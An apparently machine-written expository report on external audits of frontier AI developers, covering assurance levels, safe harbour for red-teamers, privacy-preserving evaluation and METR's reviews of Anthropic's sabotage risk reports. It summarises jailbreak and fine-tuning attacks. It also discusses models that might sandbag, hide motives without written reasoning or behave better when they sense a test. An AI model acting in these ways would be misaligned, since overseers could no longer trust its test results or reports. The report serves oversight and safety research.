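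*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for audits of whole companies. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. The paper defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

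The paper recommends extending audits beyond released products because an auditor can judge a model correctly and still misjudge its developer. It calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways to make one.

Auditors may examine only the safest of a developer's models. A developer usually also has research models, previews for partners and custom versions for particular customers, any of which could be more dangerous than the flagship product. The developer may also change the product after the audit, for example by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may cause harm inside an agent that splits a job into many small steps. Finally, a company that guards its public product well may still guard its training servers badly, and thieves who steal the weights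 can run the model without the filters that the auditors tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Auditors can use records of computer use to find a training run that the company has not mentioned. They can also interview staff to learn whether they follow the written release policy or work around it.

### Four levels of assurance

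Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, its reasoning and word scores, some internal documents, a few key staff | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
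| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of computer use, unredacted safety arguments, staff from several departments | Problems in anything they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions, with authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or the hardware |
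| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings and chips | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit relies largely on what the company tells the auditors. After three weeks of testing, they might report that they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but readers can infer little from it about the company's other models, and it goes out of date quickly.

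At AAL-2, the auditors gather most of the evidence themselves. They re-run a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers get, and compare the release checklist with what happened. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it would not expose a company that set out to deceive the auditors, because they assume their sample is typical of the rest.

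AAL-3 auditors would stay for years and watch major training runs and releases as they happen. Someone other than the company would have to pay them. At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do it. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control, and suggest that a US–China agreement on AI safety might one day need audits this strict. Several teams would work independently, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

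The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models among the first audits at that level. Most evaluations fall well short of AAL-1 because most evaluators have only the access any customer has. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimated that AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026.

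For example, AAL-2 access would cover most of the records and interviews that an outsider would need to check Anthropic's claim that AI has not doubled the pace of its research. The outsider would need AAL-3 to be sure that Anthropic had not left any unreleased model out of the figures.

If the cost estimates are even roughly right, finding auditors is a bigger obstacle to AAL-2 than money. At $1 million each, audits of a dozen developers would cost $12 million, about a sixth of the commitments that METR announced in August 2026. But each audit takes months of work by people who understand AI evaluation, security and biology, and the independent evaluators have few such people to spare. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they know first-hand what auditing involves but also stand to gain from more of it.

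### Why the top two levels are out of reach

Brundage and colleagues say that today AAL-3 is at least very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 is infeasible. One reason is that auditors at these levels must be confident that nobody has left out anything important. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a company can switch off a safety feature with a small change. To catch hidden training runs, auditors would need compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's chips did so that a secret run shows up as unexplained use. Doing this well is still technically difficult.

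Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a suspicious outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. Countries that sign arms treaties have the same problem and have sometimes had to invent new equipment to work around it. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, might one day let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but they still need too much computation to be practical at scale.

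Even a complete audit goes out of date as soon as the company changes something. AAL-3 and AAL-4 therefore need constant monitoring that alerts auditors to changes without leaking anything else or giving hackers a way in. Brundage and colleagues suggest data diodes, devices that let information out of a data centre but not in. They also suggest the much simpler option of placing auditors inside the company with the access of an ordinary employee. American regulators already do something similar at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants.

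The paper gives early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but only if large investments began soon. It describes both dates as uncertain.

### Why developers limit access

Developers set out their case for limiting outsiders' access in the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report. It says that assessors should receive only the information they need and should first prove they can keep it secret, and that developers should protect training data and weights. Detailed descriptions of safeguards could help people get around them. Repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and an exact repeat may require systems that the developer cannot share securely.

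The Forum mentions weights only briefly. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more access, describe the security risks more fully. They worry about leaks at each access level, and that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. They add that a developer may have nobody with the time or experience to set up safeguards.

These are reasonable concerns, and evaluators do attract thieves, as METR's two security incidents in 2026 showed. But the strongest concern, the theft of weights, applies to only a few kinds of access. It is a good reason not to give anyone a copy of the model, but it hardly justifies allowing five days of testing when evaluators need 20, or stopping them from interviewing staff. The worry that know-how will leak also applies to the companies' own employees. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the bigger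 risk, because developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

The minimum information an evaluator needs also depends on what they are trying to show. Three weeks of black-box testing may be enough to look for an obvious danger, but a claim about the whole company requires far more information. In the Forum's account, the developer decides how much access to give, and so greatly affects how strong a conclusion the evaluator can reach.

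### Secure rooms and sealed computers

Evaluators can do much of this work without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which evaluators send their analysis programs to the developer's servers and get back only the results, while the weights stay on the servers. Some results are unsafe to return, because certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. Somebody therefore has to decide which requests are safe, and the paper recommends a process for settling disputes about them.

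Evaluators can also go to the developer and work in a secure room on its machines. This gives them more freedom than a remote connection and needs no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Companies considering a merger use a similar method called a clean team, a small group that sees confidential records but takes no part in decisions where those records would create a conflict of interest. But working on-site costs more, and the developer may be able to watch the tests and learn the questions.

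Privacy-preserving tools are meant to protect both sides. OpenMined, a nonprofit, builds software called PySyft that lets researchers run an approved program on data they cannot see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial at the French video platform Dailymotion. Researchers wrote code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before it ran on the company's real records. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. AI developers could use the same method to let outsiders search logs of real use without showing them anyone's conversations. Those logs are the evidence that would most tighten the 3/n bound.

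OpenMined then ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI using a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that hides its contents from both parties and issues a certificate showing which program it ran. AISI's questions and Anthropic's model went into the enclave, and only an evaluation that both sides had approved could run. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial as a small-scale test on Nvidia H100 chips. The evaluation took less than two hours, but the model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the biology questions were already public, so neither side had a real secret at stake. Beers and Toner acknowledge that the largest models would need significant engineering work, but still conclude that developers can no longer treat privacy and security as conclusive reasons to refuse access. A trial with GPT-2 is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

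A later pilot provides better evidence. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and the Singapore institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, so it could not train the model to pass the test next time. Flash-Lite is a commercial model, although one of Google's smaller ones. But these were still black-box tests, so they do not show that enclaves can support the deeper analysis that AL3 requires.

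The tools also let the developer decide which questions to answer. In every OpenMined deployment that Beers and Toner describe, the system's owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner want laws that would require owners to cooperate with important research they would rather refuse, and that would protect the researchers from lawsuits and account bans.

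## Legal protection for researchers who test without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a publicly sold model without the developer's help. But most developers' terms forbid many worthwhile tests, and a researcher who breaks those terms can lose the account or, at least in theory, be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper draws heavily on the experience of its 23 authors, many of whom had run such tests.

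### How the terms get in the way

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as generate hate speech or bypass its safety restrictions. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, and the developer can respond by closing the account or going to court. A researcher testing whether a model will write hate speech has to ask it for some, and the request itself may break the rules. In early 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney all prohibited much of this testing.

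Companies enforce these terms unevenly. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. After he reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney's blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. For an academic, losing an account can also stop unrelated research that depends on the same model.

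Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Lawyers can argue about whether a jailbreak counts. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against those who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. The paper's closest example from generative AI is a copyright dispute in which OpenAI sought to dismiss a New York Times lawsuit by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The evidence for suspensions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that developers sue safety researchers, though even a small chance of a lawsuit may deter a graduate student.

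### What seven developers promised

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024.

| Developer | Protection for outside testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users some reason | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some model-safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
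| Meta | Security research only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests, but makes no legal promise | No | No | No |
| Google | None for model flaws | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

Security research here means looking for conventional faults, such as a way into another user's account. It does not cover jailbreaks or harmful answers, which most people testing a safety claim would look for. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so each company would judge researchers whose findings embarrassed it. OpenAI's promise was the widest in the table, but the company added the part about model safety only after reading a draft of the paper, and the authors still found its scope unclear.

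These policies influence which models people study. Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own machines without risking suspension. The authors and their colleagues also described people choosing milder topics to avoid trouble, or sharing serious findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway. The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone the rules deterred entirely, so it cannot show how much research never happened.

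### A legal promise and a technical one

A developer that offers the proposed legal safe harbour gives up its claims under both American laws and waives any of its terms that forbid the research. If somebody else sues, the developer makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith. In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service, and if they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. Researchers can defend their conduct in court, so the developer does not have the final say on whether they acted in good faith.

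A company can give up only its own legal claims, so its promise not to sue does not prevent a criminal prosecution. In some countries, making an image model produce certain material is a crime, even as a test. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance on such cases or, where necessary, write protections into law.

The legal promise also leaves the developer free to close researchers' accounts, so the paper proposes a technical safe harbour as well. This is harder to design because a researcher who asks a model for help with a weapon can look the same as a criminal who does. One option is to let universities, nonprofits or government bodies each approve their own researchers and answer for any misuse of their access keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. A developer could still weaken the scheme by picking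 only a few partners or leaving out its critics. The paper therefore suggests that the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing resources with researchers, should help choose the partners.

If developers won't hand over that decision, the paper proposes a fair appeals process instead. Researchers would register their names, institution, topics and timetable in advance. When an account breaks the usage policy, the company would check whether the activity matches the registered plan and whether the researcher followed the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in about 30 days.

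The legal promise depends only on how researchers behave, but the appeals process, as sketched, also depends on whether they belong to a recognised institution. An independent artist like Southen might therefore be protected from a lawsuit but still lose his account.

An open letter published with the paper asked developers to adopt both promises. Later that month, it had more than 300 signatories, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. They included the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024).

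### What software security does better

Longpre and colleagues borrowed most of their proposal from software security. Security researchers have also faced legal threats, but many companies now publish rules for reporting flaws, and some pay for the reports. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

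Software researchers can also report a flaw that affects several companies to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which coordinates disclosures through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes a newer government clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which checks reports of software flaws found by AI and removes duplicates. Gold Eagle was not set up for flaws in AI itself, such as jailbreaks.

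Longpre and others proposed ways to fill this gap in a 2025 sequel, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want a standard form for flaw reports, so that developers can reproduce and sort them, and disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs. They also want shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone the flaw affects. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, had described the problem at an October 2024 workshop. He said penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, have rules about whom to tell and when, but that when he found a flaw in an AI system, he mostly just wrote a paper and posted it online. According to the policy blog Freedom to Tinker, he gave the example of a fault in a model that other companies build into their products. It isn't clear whether a researcher who finds such a fault should tell only the developer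 or those companies too.

A useful report of an AI flaw has to include a failure rate, because a model may give a dangerous answer only once in 500 attempts, whereas a software bug often appears every time someone repeats the same steps. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit is sensible for someone who has found a way into a database, but it could rule out the repeated testing needed to measure how often a model fails.

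People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. A bug that leaks passwords is clearly one, but people may disagree about whether an answer is politically biased or balanced. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a framework for "coordinated flaw disclosures" that includes a process for settling such disputes.

AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. The usual 90 days of secrecy give a software company time to write a patch, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model, and retraining may not remove the fault. Under a European security standard, developers should have contingency plans for models they cannot easily update, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. If the same attack works on several companies' models, telling only one company leaves the others exposed, but telling them all makes a leak more likely.

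### Why widen the pool

The main argument for protecting uninvited testers is that developers choose the invited ones. OpenAI vets the members of its Red Teaming Network, commissions their work and decides who does it. CyberScoop reports that some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Developers also run researcher access programmes, which may give approved outsiders free credits or deeper access to released models. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that these programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

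METR and Apollo together had only about 50 technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count. A safe harbour could add university researchers, security specialists and people who speak languages that a developer's own testers do not. These people can test for as long as they like, and a safe harbour would cost developers little because the outside testers often pay for their own use of the model and need no supervision.

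Uninvited researchers have already made important discoveries. Some showed that users could get around some models' safety training by writing in languages that were rare in the training data. Others used developers' own fine-tuning services to remove safety training without the developers noticing. These researchers had no safe harbour, so it's hard to say how much more they would find with one.

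### Two objections

The risk that criminals would claim to be researchers seems a weak objection to the legal promise. The promise protects only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules, and the threat of a lawsuit over terms of service is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack.

The technical promise, not to suspend a tester's account, is riskier because such an account is valuable to a criminal from the first day, and an investigation afterwards may come too late. Looser filters, a related privilege, can also be valuable. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the normal filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the looser filters that Anthropic gives approved red teams, the model met no blocks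 and completed 34. An impostor would gain a lot from such access, but an honest tester would learn little about what the model can do without it.

Anthropic's programme also shows that a developer can vet outsiders at some scale. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the basic tier within a few days, while reviews for the red-team tier may take a few weeks. But participants use Claude to test other systems, and the programme isn't meant for checking Anthropic's claims about Claude. Anthropic makes the decisions, with help from the US government for the most sensitive tier, and bars individual researchers from the red-team tier. A similar process run by an independent body could reduce the risk of impostors using a technical safe harbour, though it would shut out some of the people the proposal was meant to protect. Longpre and colleagues accept that they have not fully addressed the counterarguments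 and that the trade-off needs more evidence.

The other objection is that uninvited testers can't examine unreleased or internal models, and a safe harbour doesn't change that. They usually have only black-box access to public models, so finding no problems proves little. The developer may also change the model halfway through a study. Invited evaluators often have too little access as well, as Charnock and colleagues point out, but they can at least ask for more.

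The value of legal protection depends on the claim being checked. Uninvited testers are well suited to checking whether a product's safeguards work, because each new attacker may try something that the others missed. It is much harder for them to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since the product's filters may hide it. They can learn almost nothing about how a company uses AI in its own research. A wider pool of testers therefore adds expertise where outsiders already have some access, but someone inside the company is still needed to check claims that depend on internal evidence.

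### What developers and lawmakers have adopted

Progress since 2024 has mostly been on legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service and to support them if a third party sues, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but they apply only to systems that the company owns or controls. The published summary includes nothing about independent decisions on access or appeals against suspension. CyberScoop noted at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own programmes.

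American law has changed less. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department to clarify this but had received no further guidance when it published its own standard. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten state frontier AI bills it reviewed. Such research differs slightly from testing the AI itself, but researchers who do either could face similar legal uncertainty.

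The European Union has gone furthest. Under its Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced models agree to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market. The access includes the version with the fewest safety restrictions and, where available, the model's reasoning. Developers also agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules. They can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, which is roughly half the 90 days common in software security.

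The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

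The code includes both parts of the safe harbour and gives deeper access than Longpre and colleagues asked for. But each developer writes its own criteria for selecting evaluators, and may skip this step if it can show that a model is as safe as an earlier one. The ban on retaliation appears to cover only evaluators the developer has selected, which would leave out anyone who tests a model without asking first.

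## METR's outside reviews, from GPT-4 to the Frontier Risk Report

Evaluators invited by a developer have to accept its conditions. METR has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under such conditions since at least 2023. It has published many of them, so readers can follow how its access grew and how much control the companies kept.

### The GPT-4 test

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave METR access to the model as one of the expert teams it invited to look for dangers. One concern was power-seeking, meaning that a model might gain resources or influence that nobody had given it. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. It announced its present name in December 2023 as it became a separate organisation, according to METR's list of its work.

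ARC Evals could use several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune any of them. In a passage METR quotes from the GPT-4 system card, which was published with the finished model, OpenAI said that the final version could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. Weaknesses in both areas had held the early versions back, so their failures were poor evidence about the released model. OpenAI added that a reliable judgement would require ARC Evals to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

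Some people nevertheless thought METR was an auditor. METR corrected them in a statement that described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of the work, and METR was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence a release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

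METR said in the same statement that it was interested in formal evaluations. Taking them on would depend on whether governments required companies to give access, whether the companies wanted to work with METR, and whether METR could hire enough people without neglecting its research into better tests.

### An argument over who could audit

In October 2024 people from Anthropic and METR argued about these obstacles in an online discussion of Anthropic's newly revised Responsible Scaling Policy. An Anthropic employee wrote that a more ambitious policy would include strong third-party auditing, but considered it "a fabricated option" for now. The employee knew of no third party that could do it and cited METR's own disclaimer. Anthropic had promised to seek outside experts' comments on its safety reports and was funding new evaluators.

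A critic of Anthropic replied that METR, in its disclaimer, had blamed secrecy and poor access, and that the company could change both. It could commit to sharing models before release, give METR better access and let METR publish something about the results. The critic also pointed out that an audit could cover a company's security as well as its models.

A METR staff member then accepted part of Anthropic's case, saying that METR couldn't promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice and didn't want to discourage anyone from starting a competitor. But the staff member called companies' willingness to share access and information "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise", especially for work that needs few people, such as commenting on a draft safety policy, going through a checklist of good testing practice, or placing one METR employee inside a company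 to observe. If METR had a formal agreement with a company and missed an evaluation for lack of staff, it would expect to say publicly that it was at fault.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since a developer looks better if no competent auditor exists and an evaluator looks better if companies are shutting it out. They were also talking about different jobs. The Anthropic employee meant a strong audit, which could occupy much of METR's small staff for months, while METR meant smaller jobs that a few people could do if a company gave them access. Anthropic and METR tried one of these smaller jobs in 2025.

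### Checking Anthropic's argument about sabotage

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the models Anthropic was selling in summer 2025 would act against human wishes and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later take on, along with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

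The report examines nine ways a model could do such damage, such as poisoning the training data of later models or distorting decisions inside a government. It makes three general claims about Claude Opus 4, the main model it covers: the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

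METR's task was to find weak points in this argument, a narrower job than assessing the risk from scratch. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process of about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, including the passages it planned to withhold from the public, and a draft of the internal review. The team also received samples of data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model fell below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could also talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

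METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment depended on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities. Others were that no earlier version had been seen underperforming on purpose, that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning, and that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen from the model. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

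To test those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal chat system for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could privately contact volunteers and other employees to arrange one-to-one interviews. But by the time METR finished its review, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the checklist.

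### What the questions turned up

METR's written questions produced a clearer result than the interview. Anthropic first replied that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. Such pressure can make reasoning traces misleading. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside the company.

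A few outsiders who could not compel Anthropic to do anything had corrected its understanding of its own model. They needed expertise to know that the question mattered, but only people at Anthropic could look up the answer. The episode supports what the METR staff member had written a year earlier about small jobs and access.

METR graded 16 claims from the report, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's objections by then, although some objections in the final version were new.

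The most important disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could conceal bad motives without reasoning in writing. Anthropic argued that it could not, and that it would therefore give itself away. METR thought that training might instead make the model habitually leave such motives unmentioned, so that it would need no written plan. METR doubted Anthropic's behavioural tests for the same reason, because Opus 4 might recognise a test without saying so and behave better than usual, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The other significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

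METR also thought Anthropic overstated the strength of some of its evidence. In earlier exercises, auditors had found a fault that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. But that fault was broad and easy to trigger, so METR learned little about whether Anthropic would catch a rarer or subtler one. Anthropic had also cited how easy Opus 4 was to jailbreak as a sign that it was limited on complex tasks, but METR considered this barely evidence.

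None of this changed METR's overall verdict that the risk was low, because Opus 4 was not very capable and METR's experience with earlier models made hidden scheming seem unlikely. The first reason would not apply to a much stronger model.

### What METR took on trust

Anthropic gave METR estimates of effective compute, the computing power that would have been needed to match a model's performance without better algorithms. Anthropic used these estimates to support its argument that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from earlier models. METR received some details of the method but could not directly check the estimates. It also had to rely on Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a sabotage-related breach of the company's safety policy.

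METR acknowledged at the time that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. One outside commentator thought a review like this could be fairly accurate as long as companies and their staff didn't brazenly lie, but worried that once the risks and the pressure on everyone involved were greater, a company might choose a reviewer who was likely to agree with it.

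Readers in turn had to trust METR about the passages that Anthropic withheld, which covered how the company filters training data, how it trains models and how its models differ. METR confirmed that the public version marked every cut, and judged that most of the missing text would have helped competitors without telling the public much. It asked Anthropic to summarise the evidence on how the models differ, because this was the only withheld material that affected its assessment. Anthropic then added some details to the public report.

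METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication. Both sides understood informally that the review was meant to protect secrets, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR says it did not alter its conclusions or tone because of the process.

### Two harsher reviews in 2026

METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in the first half of 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. One was a new sabotage report. The other was the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers automated research and development (R&D), meaning the danger that a model could do the work of researchers in AI or another risky field.

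| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated R&D section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review published | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Length of review | About 10 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 9 weeks |
| METR on the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| Anthropic's control over METR's text | Review before publication | Review and a right of veto | Review and a right of veto |
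| Changes to METR's text | None | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less | None |

The veto was a serious limit, because Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing either 2026 review. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if one never appeared. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says METR wants future agreements to give companies control only over sensitive information.

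METR also changed how it published its reviews. In 2025 readers saw only its comments on the final version of Anthropic's report, after Anthropic had dealt with many of its objections. In 2026 METR published two reviews of each document, one of the version it first received and one that took account of Anthropic's corrections. Readers can compare the two to see which problems Anthropic fixed only because an outsider had objected. For the sabotage report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after the revisions. METR (2026) recommends the first review of that report.

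METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report, and some of the answers revealed flaws in Anthropic's work. Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to do covert side tasks had methodological problems and probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. METR also learned that an automated scan for bad incentives in the training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had people do a basic check of those tasks, which removed much of METR's concern.

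METR had two larger objections. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests for misalignment, and it knew of several minor kinds of misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Most of that evidence came from a survey of 16 employees.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

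The same survey was central to the section on automated R&D. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it near zero. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might nudge staff towards reassuring answers. In its own experiments with programmers, it had found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

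Five of the 16 initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic followed up with them, but did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied less risk. It concluded that the five had either misunderstood the threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey.

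Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that this counted a missing response as a negative one. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one unknown. The mistake was small, but readers of the public report could not have spotted it. METR found it because Anthropic had shared details of the follow-up.

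More broadly, METR criticized Anthropic for trying to rule out only full automation. An AI that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction of research could still speed up progress enormously. METR investigated that possibility inside Anthropic later in the year, as Zvi describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

From the evidence in the risk report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because the model had been on sale for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Checking the second reason takes no special access, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model. A company that wants a useful verdict before release has to provide stronger evidence.

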